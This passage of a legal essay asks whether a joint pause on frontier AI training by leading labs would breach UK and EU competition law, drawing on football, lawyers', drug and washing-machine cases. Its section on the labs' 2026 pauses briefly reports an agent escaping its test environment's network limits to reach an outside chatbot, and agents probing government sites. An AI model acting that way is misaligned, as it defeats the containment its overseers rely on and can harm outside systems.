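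However, a lab cannot avoid the object category just by having a believable reason other than profit. In *Deckers*, the Tribunal relied on a passage in *Generics* about payments whose only plausible explanation was the companies' shared interest in not competing. It inferred that an agreement's aim decides whether the agreement falls into the object category. Green rejected this reading because the passage was about an argument based on patent rights.

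Whichever version a UK court uses, the benefit must be to competition. The CJEU's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026) is the most useful judgment on what that means. When Covid stopped Portuguese football in March 2020, the top two divisions each had ten fixtures left. In April, the First Division clubs agreed not to hire any player who ended his contract with another club because of the pandemic. Most Second Division clubs joined the next day. Portugal's competition authority found a restriction by object, and the clubs appealed.

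The CJEU considered the agreement a "manifest restriction" of competition to recruit players. But many contracts were due to expire on 30 June, before the delayed season could end. Richer clubs could then have signed their rivals' players mid-season and made the results less fair. The CJEU said the Portuguese court could find that the agreement had a pro-competitive aim as well as an anticompetitive one, because competition on the pitch depends on reasonably stable teams. It called this "fundamentally different" from a case where the other aim is legitimate but neutral for competition.

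The Portuguese court makes the final classification. Under the CJEU's ruling, the agreement restricts competition by object unless a close examination of its content, aims and context provides specific reasons, related to competition, why it does not. The CJEU also said that an emergency like the pandemic does not by itself justify an exception to the ban on restrictive agreements, though courts must consider how it changed the market.

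Commentators disagreed about how much the ruling allows. The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-133/24* (2026), said the clubs' agreement "can potentially be compatible" with EU law. A Spanish commercial law blog subtitled its post *Tondela Ruling* (2026) "cartels are prohibited except if they are benign cartels". Clifford Chance's *When Is a No-Poach Agreement a ‘By-Object’ Restriction?* (2026) warned against reading too much into the judgment. This seems right, because the clubs face a presumption against them and need particular facts to overcome it.

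Preventing a cyberattack on hospitals would be an excellent reason for an AI pause, but it would not make the labs compete harder or better. Under the distinction in *Tondela*, it looks like a legitimate aim that is neutral for competition. A UK court would be free to disagree with *Tondela*, which was decided after 2020, but the *Generics* test also refers to pro-competitive effects and is harder to depart from.

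The labs could reply that a disaster would damage competition too. It might bankrupt some of them, or governments might respond by banning frontier models or handing the whole field to one company. An agreement that prevented the disaster would preserve competition between them.

This argument has some merit, but it would apply to many other industries. Chemical companies could say the same about a serious accident, and banks about a financial crisis. The Portuguese clubs could also point to a definite threat, because known contracts were due to expire on a known date. And the CJEU accepted that football clubs have a shared interest in balanced teams because they need one another to produce a competition, whereas a lab can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

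Protecting public trust in AI is a better argument about competition. Most customers cannot tell how safe a model is. A careful lab that cannot prove it is careful gains few customers by spending more on safety, and an accident at a careless rival may put people off every lab's products. A common test with published results could let customers compare models and encourage labs to compete on safety, which would benefit competition in the ordinary sense.

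However, the benefit comes from the test and the published results, so it supports common standards more than a pause. Customers cannot learn from a cap which of the remaining models is safest. The argument might support a short delay while outside evaluators finish a test that customers would then rely on, because the delay would help make the results comparable. The argument would be much weaker for a cap that continued after the test was ready.

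### Rules for lawyers and swimmers

The argument from public aims suits AI safety better, because the aim does not have to be good for competition. It comes from *Wouters* (2002), which concerned a Dutch Bar rule against lawyers forming partnerships with accountants. The CJEU accepted that the rule was liable to limit "production and technical development", since a combined firm might have offered clients new services. But it held that the rule did not infringe the ban on restrictive agreements, because the Bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary to keep lawyers independent, avoid conflicts of interest and protect clients' secrets. Accountants were not under the same duties.

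The CJEU's words about the Dutch rule also appear in section 2(2)(b) of the Competition Act. In *Wouters*, therefore, a rule that limited technical development was lawful because of its public purpose and did not need an exemption.

The CJEU extended the reasoning to sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006). Two long-distance swimmers, banned after testing positive for the steroid nandrolone, argued that the anti-doping rules restricted their economic freedom and that the permitted level was too low. The CJEU held that sporting rules are not automatically exempt from competition law, but that penalties for doping are inherent in running fair competitions. The swimmers had not shown that the limit or the penalties were excessive.

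As the CJEU now states the test, a restriction falls outside the prohibition if:

- it pursues a legitimate objective in the public interest that is not itself anticompetitive,
- the means are genuinely necessary for that objective,
- any restriction of competition that comes with them goes no further than necessary, and in particular does not eliminate all competition.

The party relying on the test must prove its case with convincing arguments and evidence. UK law seems similar. In *Ping*, the CMA cited *Racecourse Association v OFT* (2005), where the Tribunal placed the evidential burden of a necessity argument on the business making it.

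The *Wouters* test is attractive to a lab because, unlike exemption, it does not require customers to receive a fair share of the benefits. A pause might mostly protect people who never use AI, and their safety could count directly under this test. The labs would have little trouble showing that preventing large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of control is in the public interest.

Necessity would be much harder to show. In *API* (2014), the CJEU applied the same test to minimum charges for Italian road haulage, which the authorities defended on road safety grounds, arguing that cheap hauliers might neglect their lorries or make drivers work too long. The CJEU rejected the defence because the rules referred to safety only in general terms, and because other laws, such as those on rest periods and vehicle checks, dealt with the danger more directly. A compute limit is more closely linked to the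 danger than a minimum price is, since more training compute tends to produce a more capable model. But a court might still ask why the labs did not agree on stronger containment, which deals directly with the danger that a model will escape.

### *Superleague* and the choice for UK courts

In *European Superleague* (2023), the CJEU held that the *Wouters* test is not available for conduct that restricts competition by object. FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football and ran their own competitions, required new club competitions to get their approval and threatened clubs and players that joined an unapproved one. The CJEU held that these powers restricted competition by object because no transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria governed their use.

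The CJEU confirmed this in *Tondela*, explaining that the harm from a restriction by object is "too great for it to be regarded as justified and proportionate". Such an agreement can still qualify for exemption, but the parties cannot avoid the exemption conditions by pointing to a public aim. If the Portuguese court decides that the clubs' agreement restricted competition by effect but not by object, the clubs can still use the *Wouters* test.

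Under EU law, the classification of a pause therefore decides both how much evidence a regulator needs and whether labs can rely on a public aim without meeting the exemption conditions. A lab with strong evidence of danger could be unable to use it under *Wouters* because a court thought the agreement looked too much like an ordinary output restriction.

UK courts do not have to accept that limit, because it comes from *Superleague*, which was decided after 2020. *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* are among the older EU judgments that the Court of Appeal in *Deckers* called "presumptively binding". A UK court could therefore hold that a necessary safety rule falls outside Chapter I even if it would otherwise restrict competition by object.

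A lab could argue that neither of the older judgments contains the limit that the CJEU announced in 2023. It could also cite *API*, where the CJEU applied the whole necessity test to minimum charges, even though price fixing is the standard example of a restriction by object. The court would have had no reason to examine road safety if the defence was never available for that kind of restriction.

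The CMA could answer that *Superleague* only made explicit what was implicit in the older cases. In *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*, the CJEU dealt with restrictive effects that came with a rule made for another purpose, and it did not classify either rule as a restriction by object. The CMA could add that the Court of Appeal emphasised consistency in *Deckers* because businesses need to know what the law is. The court discussed *Superleague* at length, treating it as confirming earlier law on how to identify a restriction by object, but that discussion did not cover the *Wouters* defence.

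A UK court would probably follow *Superleague* if competitors had agreed to a plain cut in output and added a safety reason. The outcome is harder to predict for a carefully designed safety rule. After *Ping*, a judge could consider whether the rule was justified before deciding if it had a restrictive object. If the evidence was convincing, the judge could decline to classify the rule as a restriction by object, examine its effects, and then apply *Wouters* without disagreeing with the CJEU.

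### Could the labs regulate themselves?

Suppose the labs set up an association open to every frontier developer. It forbids members to train a model above a certain amount of compute until independent experts confirm that the lab can contain it. The labs would say that they are doing what the Dutch Bar did, using specialist knowledge to protect the public from a danger that members might otherwise ignore under commercial pressure. No UK statute sets a compute limit, and the labs' staff have said that a lab cannot slow down alone. If the association waited for Parliament to act, a lab might build the dangerous model first.

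Under *Tondela*, the labs would not lose the *Wouters* defence simply because their rule began as an agreement between companies. The CJEU said that the *Wouters* test could apply to any coordination between an association and its member businesses, whatever form it took. It rejected the argument, made by the Portuguese authority and the European Commission, that the test applied only to conduct that could take the form of formal rules made by an association.

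The best reply is that nobody has given the labs the job of regulating their industry. Dutch law gave the Bar the power to regulate lawyers, and sports bodies have established roles that public authorities often recognise. In *Tondela*, the CJEU distinguished rules that such bodies make as part of their missions from an agreement between clubs, even though the league's president was present when the clubs made it. The labs' own association would look more like the clubs. Its members would also gain commercially if they all spent less on competing to train larger models.

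The CJEU raised a related concern in *Generics*, saying that enforcing the law is a job for public authorities, not private companies. That remark was about patents and medicines, and the labs could reply that there is no statute on compute to enforce. But the absence of a law can also mean that Parliament has not decided to restrict training, which makes it harder for competitors to claim they are acting for the public when they restrict it themselves.

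US law is stricter. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competitive bidding for engineering work would endanger the public, and held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. The labs would have more room under *Wouters* to argue that racing is dangerous, but they would still have to prove that their rule was necessary and proportionate.

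The association would need to take particular care with its powers over outsiders. If the labs persuaded cloud companies to refuse large training runs that the association had not approved, its members would be deciding whether a new rival could enter their market. FIFA and UEFA had a similar conflict of interest in *Superleague*, where they had the power to block rival competitions. The Court of Appeal stressed in *Deckers* that the CJEU had condemned those powers because the two bodies dominated football across the EU. An association of all the leading labs could have comparable control over frontier AI. Its position would be stronger if it published its criteria in advance, left decisions to people with no stake in a lab, and let rejected developers appeal.

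Even then, a court would compare the compute limit with less restrictive rules. The association might show that containment tests cannot yet detect some dangerous abilities, so that limiting compute is the only reliable precaution for now. That would be a reason to review the limit as the tests improved. It would not support a limit fixed for several years, or one that also covered smaller models the existing tests could check.

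## Measuring harm when the loss is innovation

If a court decides that the labs' pause is not harmful enough by nature to restrict competition by object, the CMA or a claimant could still succeed by proving that it harms competition in practice, which is how the French banks eventually lost. Harm is easier to prove when prices change. An economist can compare what a cartel's customers paid with what they would otherwise have paid, but after an AI pause subscribers might pay the same as before. They lose a better model, or some months of using one.

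### What the effects test compares

Under UK government guidance, appreciable harm to innovation alone can make an agreement between competitors a restriction of competition by effect, even if price and output stay the same. The *Buist* subscribers complain that they will get less for the same money, which would therefore be a recognised kind of harm in the UK.

To judge how much an agreement matters, the CMA usually defines a market, meaning the products that customers would accept as substitutes and the area where they buy them. This is awkward for frontier AI because customers differ in which substitutes they would accept. A software company that pays for the best coding agent may not accept a free chatbot instead, while someone who wants help with letters probably would. The leading labs would hold most of a market limited to the most capable models, but a smaller share of one that included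 every chatbot. A pause also affects models that nobody has bought yet, so current sales reflect only part of the competition at stake.

The test then compares the market under the agreement with the counterfactual, which the CJEU said in *MasterCard* (2014) must be realistic. In the counterfactual to a pause, each lab has the same safety concerns and the same investors but no promise from its rivals, so one cannot assume that every lab would train as fast as its chips allow.

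The parties' market power matters too. The CMA defines market power to include the ability to profitably keep innovation below competitive levels for a time, as well as the ability to keep prices high. The level required is lower than for dominance under the Act's separate ban on abuse. If four labs could hold back better models for six months without losing many subscribers, that would be good evidence of market power.

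The Chapter I prohibition does not cover very small agreements. The CMA has regard to a European Commission notice under which an agreement between competitors has no appreciable effect on competition if their combined share of any affected market is no more than 10%. Together, the leading labs would exceed that share of any plausible market.

### A cheaper drug that might have arrived sooner

The labs could argue that nobody knows whether a delayed model would have worked or passed its safety tests. Drug companies made a similar argument in the paroxetine case, which also produced the *Generics* test for restrictions of competition by object.

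GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold the antidepressant paroxetine under the brand name Seroxat. Two makers of unbranded medicines, Generics (UK) and Alpharma, planned to sell cheaper versions, which GSK said would infringe its patents. Each settled with GSK in 2002, before a court had ruled on the dispute, and agreed not to launch its own version for the time being. In return, GSK gave each company money and a limited amount of GSK's paroxetine to sell. Alpharma received at least £11.8 million in cash and other benefits, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

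The CMA decided in 2016 that the companies had broken UK and EU competition law by delaying cheaper versions of paroxetine (case summarised in Brick Court Chambers' *CAT final judgment in paroxetine appeals*, 2021). The difficulty on appeal was that GSK might have won its patent disputes. If it had, the cheaper drugs would have stayed off the market anyway, and the settlements would have changed nothing for patients or the NHS.

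In 2018 the Competition Appeal Tribunal was inclined to agree with the CMA that the two generic companies were potential competitors of GSK, but it first referred several questions to the CJEU. One was whether the CMA, to prove a restriction by effect, had to show that the generic company would probably have won its patent case or got a less restrictive settlement. In *Generics v Competition and Markets Authority* (2020), the CJEU held that the CMA did not have to show either. The counterfactual is meant to establish the realistic possibilities, and the chance of winning is only one factor in determining them.

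Some invented figures show why the probability needn't be above 50%. Suppose a generic company had a 40% chance of winning its patent case and, if it won, would have halved the price of a £20 packet. Without a settlement, the most likely price was still £20, but the average over both outcomes was £16. If the patent owner pays the company to stay out, customers lose the chance of a £10 packet. That chance had value even though they would probably have gone on paying £20.

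In *Generics (UK) Limited v Competition and Markets Authority* (2021), the Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected the remaining challenges to the infringement finding. Frontier Economics, one of whose economists had been an expert for the CMA, reports in *CAT rejects appeal by GSK and others against “pay for delay” infringement* that the Tribunal found the agreements had both the object and the effect of restricting competition. The Tribunal cut the fines, partly because this kind of infringement had been new when the companies committed it, according to Ashurst's *CAT confirms infringement in paroxetine pay-for-delay case but slashes fines* (2021). Labs might get a similar reduction for a new kind of agreement, but the drug companies were still liable even though their kind of infringement was new.

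In an AI case, the CMA could therefore rely on a realistic possibility that one or more labs would have released something better during the pause. It would not have to prove that a particular model would probably have come out on a particular date. The labs are actual competitors, so the only uncertainty is about their next products.

Even so, the evidence in the paroxetine case was better in two ways. First, GSK's payments showed that it took the threat of competition seriously, because a company sure of its patents has less reason to pay a rival to stay away. A simple pause between AI labs involves no such payments. Second, the theory could be tested when Apotex, a generic manufacturer outside the agreements, brought its own paroxetine to the UK in December 2003. The CMA said that average prices fell by more than 70% over the next two years. An AI pause might produce a comparable test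 if an outsider released a much better model partway through, but prices might not fall.

The case also shows how much can depend on market definition. Bristows criticised the Tribunal for apparently defining the market one way before generic companies were preparing to enter and another way afterwards, which the firm thought made "little legal or economic sense". The same problem could arise if outside developers came close to the frontier during a pause. The market might include only the leading labs' models in January but several others as well by June, and the lawyers would have to decide which date to use when defining it.

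### How the Commission looked for lost research in Dow/DuPont

Paroxetine was a finished drug, whereas a pause might stop a training run before anyone knows what the model could do. The best-known case about losing research at that stage is the merger of Dow and DuPont, two American chemical companies that both developed pesticides. The European Commission approved it in March 2017 on condition that DuPont sold a large part of its pesticide business. The legal test for mergers differs from the Chapter I test, but the authority has to predict the same kind of loss.

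Kerber (2018), in *Dow/DuPont*, divides the competition that worried the Commission into four types:

- price competition between products already on sale,
- competition from new pesticides that were likely to reach the market,
- overlapping lines of research, which the merged company might stop, delay or redirect,
- the research effort of the whole industry.

An agreement to hold back a finished AI model would mainly affect competition from products close to market, as generic paroxetine was. An agreement not to start large training runs would affect overlapping research and, if most of the leading labs joined, the whole industry's research effort.

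To find overlaps, the Commission looked at what each company was trying to discover, such as a new herbicide for a particular crop. It also studied the two companies' past innovation through their patents and the new active ingredients they had brought to market. According to the Commission's statement *Commission clears merger between Dow and DuPont, subject to conditions*, only five companies in the world carried out the whole process of pesticide research and development, so the merger would have left four. In an opinion published by the Commission, an advisory committee of national authorities agreed that the merger would harm innovation competition in overlapping research lines and early pipeline products.

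The central argument was about incentives. Suppose that a new pesticide would cost £80 million to develop and would earn £100 million, of which £40 million would come from customers who now buy from a particular rival. An independent company would develop it and make £20 million. If the company owned that rival, the £40 million would only replace its own existing sales, so the new pesticide would add £60 million to its total income, less than the cost of developing it. These figures are invented, but Petit (2018) quotes the Commission making the same point in general terms. The Commission was concerned with how far one company's new products might take sales from a rival's existing products and from the rival's other future products. It supported the theory with evidence that the merged company would cut its research spending.

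DuPont had to sell its herbicide and insecticide businesses, including factories and staff. According to AlixPartners (2018), this was the first time the Commission had ordered a company to sell its global research facilities because of concerns about innovation competition. Norton Rose Fulbright's *What's new in innovation?* reports that the US Justice Department did not think innovation concerns justified such a remedy.

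An authority could look for similar evidence about AI labs, including whether their planned training runs were aimed at the same abilities, how often each had overtaken the others, and what they had written internally about losing customers to a rival's next model. In *Innovation Effects in Dow/DuPont*, Wilson (2019) used patents to examine how far the two chemical companies competed in research. Patents would probably reveal less about AI labs, which keep many of their methods secret, so the CMA would depend more on its power to demand internal documents.

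It would be easier to show that research would fall than it was in Dow/DuPont. The Commission had to predict from incentives that a merged company would do less research, whereas labs that sign a pause promise to do less of at least one kind. But the merger would have given Dow's owners DuPont's research permanently. After a pause, each lab still keeps the profit from its own next model, so it has a strong reason to prepare for the pause to end. A limit on training runs might push researchers towards cheaper methods or better safeguards in the meantime. The CMA would have to count that work as innovation too, at least where customers would value the results.

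### Whether more competition means more innovation

Petit presents the Dow/DuPont reasoning as a new theory of harm. The Commission objected that the merger would reduce research effort, including spending, whereas the usual objection to a merger is that it will raise prices. Petit also complains that the Commission replaced ordinary markets with "innovation spaces", the research targets that companies compete to reach. Without a market of existing products, an authority has no sales figures to calculate market shares from and has more difficulty judging when there are too few rivals.

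Landman (2021), in *From innovation markets to innovation spaces in Europe*, doubts that authorities can predict innovation. Landman sent the article to the CMA in January 2021 and wrote in the accompanying letter that the CMA could not do so either. This doubt is reasonable for pesticides, which take many years to develop, but weaker for a six-month AI pause, because a lab may already have a trained model, a release plan and test results. Landman's objection applies almost fully to an early research project with no clear product.

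Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that large companies with some protection from competition can afford research and expect to profit from it. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product, because part of what it earns replaces profit it already makes. The European Commission's theory in Dow/DuPont follows Arrow's logic.

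A 2005 study of British companies' patents by Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that innovation first rose with competition and then fell, in an inverted-U pattern. They argued that companies at a similar level innovate to get ahead of each other, whereas a company that is far behind may stop trying if tough competition leaves little profit from catching up. If frontier labs are at a similar level, an agreement between them would weaken the type of rivalry that most encouraged innovation in the study. The study covered patents from the late twentieth century, though, and can't show how much a pause would slow AI progress.

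Spending is also a poor measure of results. Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo showed in 2018 that a merger can increase innovation if it stops two companies from duplicating the same research. AI labs do seem to duplicate a great deal, since each pays to train its own large model for similar tasks. But a pause only postpones that duplication. The argument would better support labs that wanted to share one expensive experiment than labs that agreed to pause.

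The CMA can still treat lost innovation as harm. In its March 2021 merger guidelines, it treats companies' efforts to enter a market or improve their products as a form of competition in its own right, even if those efforts might fail. It calls this dynamic competition. The Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted this approach in *Meta Platforms v CMA* (2022). Meta had bought Giphy, a library of short moving images that had tried to sell advertising in the United States, and the CMA objected partly because Giphy might have grown into a rival in UK advertising. The guidelines and the judgment concern mergers and do not decide a Chapter I case, but they make it hard to argue that uncertain future rivalry is too speculative for UK law.

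The UK automatically exempts some joint research agreements from the Chapter I prohibition, and Pinsent Masons notes that the exemption has a separate test for companies "competing in innovation". A pause would not qualify for the exemption, because the labs would not be researching anything together. But the test shows that UK law can treat companies as rivals in research before they have competing products to sell.

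### What labs did without an agreement

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026, which makes the counterfactual for an AI pause less hypothetical than it would have been a year ago. After the Hugging Face breach in July, it immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Later, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned run of this type was still on hold while it tested smaller ones. The company said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

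The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent got around the network limits of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models but kept running ChatGPT and the company's service for software developers, as the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

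These pauses help the labs' defence because they show that a company may stop expensive work for safety reasons without a promise from its rivals. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again. Fortune (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI's teams must immediately pause a training run if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. So the CMA could not assume that, without an agreement, every lab would have trained without interruption.

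However, one pause lasted only two weeks and the other at most eleven days, although a pause can delay a model for longer than it lasts. After the September incident, for example, OpenAI decided to start a new training run instead of resuming the one in which the agent had escaped. It also kept releasing products, and by 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, from the family of models whose hacking ability had worried it in August. It would take much more evidence to show that OpenAI would have delayed a release by six months on its own.

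Not all of OpenAI's rivals stopped when it did. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This matters a great deal for the counterfactual, because when one lab pauses and another doesn't, customers who want a better model can switch and the lab that paused loses business, whereas a joint pause removes that choice.

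By late September the labs' conduct looked more alike. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. But this evidence is harder to use because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had by then been talking about safety for several weeks. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had used a staff meeting to discuss a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though consensus might be difficult. If a court later found that the labs had coordinated, it could not treat what they did under that influence as proof of what they would have done independently. The August pause is therefore better evidence, unless the talks had already begun.

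The labs face a more basic problem with this defence. Their staff said in July that competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone. If that is true, the counterfactual is a market in which nobody pauses for long, and the agreement causes nearly all of the delay. If the labs would have paused anyway, the agreement does less harm, but they will find it harder to show under section 9 that they needed it.

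### Rivals outside the agreement

The harm also depends on who is left to compete, most obviously developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models lag behind the frontier as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, which comes from China, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one.

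If the leading labs stopped releasing better models for six months and open-weight developers carried on at the same pace, the best open-weight developers would catch up after about three months. Until then, subscribers would have nothing better than the models they already used. After that, developers outside the pause could begin to supply some of the missing improvement. Amazon's model would only just have reached the level at which the leading labs had paused by the end of the six months.

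That calculation is rough because the lag varies. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew daily after that because no better open model appeared. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different method, based on how long a task models can complete, and puts the lag at about 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cybersecurity skills, so a customer who cares about security testing would wait longer than an average score suggests. Raschka also warns that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

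Open-weight developers might also slow down if they learn partly from the leading labs' models, or speed up if they saw a chance to win customers. Some evidence suggests that customers could switch easily, which would help the labs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. But a court would want to know what customers actually do, since moving a company's software and private data to another model takes time.

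Strong competitors outside the agreement help the labs in an effects case because they limit both the labs' market power and the loss to customers, but they are less helpful to the safety argument. If an outsider can release an equally capable, and therefore equally dangerous, model after three months, the labs would have to explain the purpose of the second half of their pause. They could say it gave them time to build defences, but they would then need evidence about those defences.

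### A worked example

*The figures in this example are hypothetical.* Suppose 10 million people in the UK subscribe to the participating labs' services. The labs agree on a pause that delays an improvement by six months. The improvement would have been worth £4 a month to each subscriber, after subtracting any extra charge for it. Prices stay the same throughout.

| Assumption added at each step | Calculation | Benefit deferred |
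|---|---|---|
| The agreement causes the whole delay | 10 million × £4 × 6 months | £240 million |
| There was a half chance of the same pause without an agreement | £240 million × 0.5 | £120 million |
| Outsiders supply a quarter of the gain | £120 million × 0.75 | £90 million |

The 50% chance in the second row must refer to a pause by all the participating labs. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that one lab might stop, but if its rivals had kept going, many subscribers could have switched to a better model. Six months is also many times longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. On the 2026 evidence, 50% looks generous to the labs.

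The one-quarter share in the third row is easier to connect to the open-weight lag. If outsiders offer nothing better for three months, and their share of the improvement then rises steadily to 100% at the end of the sixth month, they supply half of it on average over the second three months and a quarter over the full six. This assumes every subscriber can switch at no cost, so the true share would probably be smaller.

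Subscribers eventually get the improvement, so the table calls the benefit deferred, but they don't get back the six months without it. The loss repeats if every later improvement also arrives six months late, and shrinks if the labs keep researching during the pause and release a bigger improvement afterwards. The sum counts only paying subscribers in the UK, so it leaves out people who use free versions and businesses that build AI into their own products, whose losses could easily be larger. It also leaves out accidents and any discount a lab might have offered on its older model to keep customers from leaving for a rival's newer one.

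The £4 figure is probably the biggest weakness, because people find it hard to say what they would pay for an ability they have never used. An economist might estimate the value from how many subscribers moved to a more expensive plan after earlier improvements, but the next improvement could be much more useful or much less.

Even a perfect estimate of what subscribers lost would not prove that competition had weakened. If each lab paused independently after its own security breach, subscribers could lose the same £240 million and nobody would have infringed Chapter I. The relevant loss under the prohibition is the part that comes from replacing independent decisions with an agreement, which the second row of the example is meant to isolate.

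Competition can also weaken without any loss that appears in the sum. If the delayed model turns out to be a failure that nobody would have wanted, subscribers have lost nothing in hindsight. But while the agreement lasted, each lab knew that its rivals would not release anything better, so it had less reason to improve its own service. In the paroxetine case, the CMA likewise did not have to prove that the cheaper drug would probably have reached patients sooner. The £90 million figure would be more useful for estimating damages, or for judging under section 9 whether an agreement's benefits make up for what consumers lose, than for deciding whether the agreement restricts competition.

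### Whether averted accidents count

A safety pause might prevent a disaster costing far more than £90 million, and it would seem strange to leave out that benefit. Whether the benefit counts at this stage depends on the type of accident and who it would harm.

Some accidents affect the quality of the product. If the delayed model would have deleted its users' files or leaked their private messages, it was not really worth an extra £4 a month to them. A court can take account of that in the effects analysis because companies compete on quality, which includes safety for the user. The labs would have to explain why customers could not have judged the danger themselves and chosen a safer rival.

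An accident could also change the counterfactual. If a serious breach would have led a government to shut the industry down, the market without the agreement would have produced less innovation than first appears. *O2 Germany* (2006) supports looking at an agreement in this way. The EU's General Court annulled part of a Commission decision on a mobile network-sharing agreement because the Commission had not properly examined whether O2 could have competed effectively without the agreement. Section 60A applies to that judgment.

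The labs' case would still depend on the danger being large. Suppose a pause is certain to delay progress by six months, and removes a 30% chance of an accident that would lead to a 12-month shutdown. Without the pause, the average loss from a shutdown would be 3.6 months, so the pause would still leave subscribers worse off. It would give them faster progress on average only if the chance of a shutdown were above 50%. These figures are again invented, and a longer shutdown would lower the threshold, but a remote risk of a shutdown would do little to help the labs at this stage.

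Most of the harm people worry about would fall outside the AI market. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers, the injured patients might never have used the lab's product, and their injuries would not be harm to price, quality or innovation in that market. In *Métropole* (2001) the General Court said that an agreement's advantages should be weighed against its restrictions under exemption, not under the prohibition. Section 60A applies to that judgment too, so a UK court would be unlikely to set the patients' injuries against the subscribers' £90 million at the effects stage.

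The labs might instead describe the pause as a minor part of a larger safety project, such as a joint programme to test dangerous models. The CMA accepts that the prohibition does not cover a restriction that is objectively necessary for, and proportionate to, cooperation that does not itself harm competition. But the cooperation must be impossible without the restriction, not just harder or less profitable. A short halt while evaluators test a particular model might qualify if the test would not work on a model that kept changing, but a six-month halt to all large training runs almost certainly would not qualify.

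The patients' safety can therefore count only under section 9 or under the *Wouters* test, which remains available for a pause that restricts competition by effect alone.

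## Washing machines: a product withdrawn by agreement and then exempted

European manufacturers of washing machines once agreed to withdraw products from the market. In its *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), usually called *CECED* after the manufacturers' association, the European Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by object but exempted it, partly because it benefited the public at large.

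The date in that title should probably be January 2000. The decision cites a regulation published in June 1999, and Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000) appeared in February 2000. Under section 60A, a UK court must have regard to the decision but may disagree with it.

### An end to the least efficient machines

The manufacturers in the agreement sold about 90% of the washing machines in the European Economic Area, and more than 95% once others had joined. An EU label graded machines from A to G by the electricity they used per kilogram of washing. The manufacturers agreed to stop producing and importing classes E, F and G after 1997 and class D after 1999, except for a few types such as very small machines. Classes D to G made up only 10% to 11% of sales in 1997, but the agreement removed 1,718 of the 2,730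 models available in 1995.

The Commission found a restriction by object because the manufacturers had jointly controlled a feature on which they competed. Buyers could compare running costs from the label, and manufacturers often advertised them. Some companies already concentrated on classes A to C, and under the agreement they could be sure that their rivals would not offer less efficient machines. The Commission thought this assurance important in a stagnant market with strong competitors. Buyers also lost part of the range. Upgrading a machine to class C cost its maker between €6.30 and €60, or 1.2% to 11.5% of the average selling price. The Commission expected efficient models to replace the others, so it did not rely on a fall in the number of machines sold.

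The manufacturers had also set an average efficiency target for the whole industry, without individual quotas, and the Commission did not think this restricted competition. It also found no restriction when about twenty makers of electric motors agreed to halve their sales of inefficient motors by 2003, according to Agence Europe's *Voluntary agreement between European manufacturers of electric motors to reduce sales* (2000). AI labs would likewise find it easier to defend a shared safety target, with each lab free to choose its own contribution, than a ban on certain models.

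A UK court today might not call the washing machine ban a restriction by object. The decision predates *Cartes Bancaires*, and the CMA now accepts that competitors can often phase out unsustainable products lawfully. According to HSF Kramer's *CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023), prices must not rise appreciably, and quality and choice must not fall appreciably. That condition would make little sense if every phase-out were a restriction by object, because such restrictions are appreciable by their nature. The agreement would probably still have needed an exemption in the UK, because it removed most models and the manufacturers estimated that a slightly stricter efficiency target would raise prices by 8% to 14% in the UK and southern Europe.

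### Why the Commission exempted the ban

Section 9 of the *Competition Act 1998* exempts an agreement that meets all four of these conditions, which closely follow the EU ones:

- It contributes to improving production or distribution, or to technical or economic progress.
- It allows consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- It imposes only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving those benefits.
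- It does not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

CECED estimated that the ban would cut washing machines' electricity use in 2015 by 7.5 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of what they used in 1995. At the rate of progress between 1978 and 1994, a 20% improvement in efficiency would have taken eight years. The Commission expected the agreement to achieve that in four, and thought the agreement would probably direct research towards machines better than class A.

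Buyers would recover the increase in purchase price through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often they used the machine and the price of electricity. The average machine lasted 12 years, so most buyers would save much more than the extra they paid.

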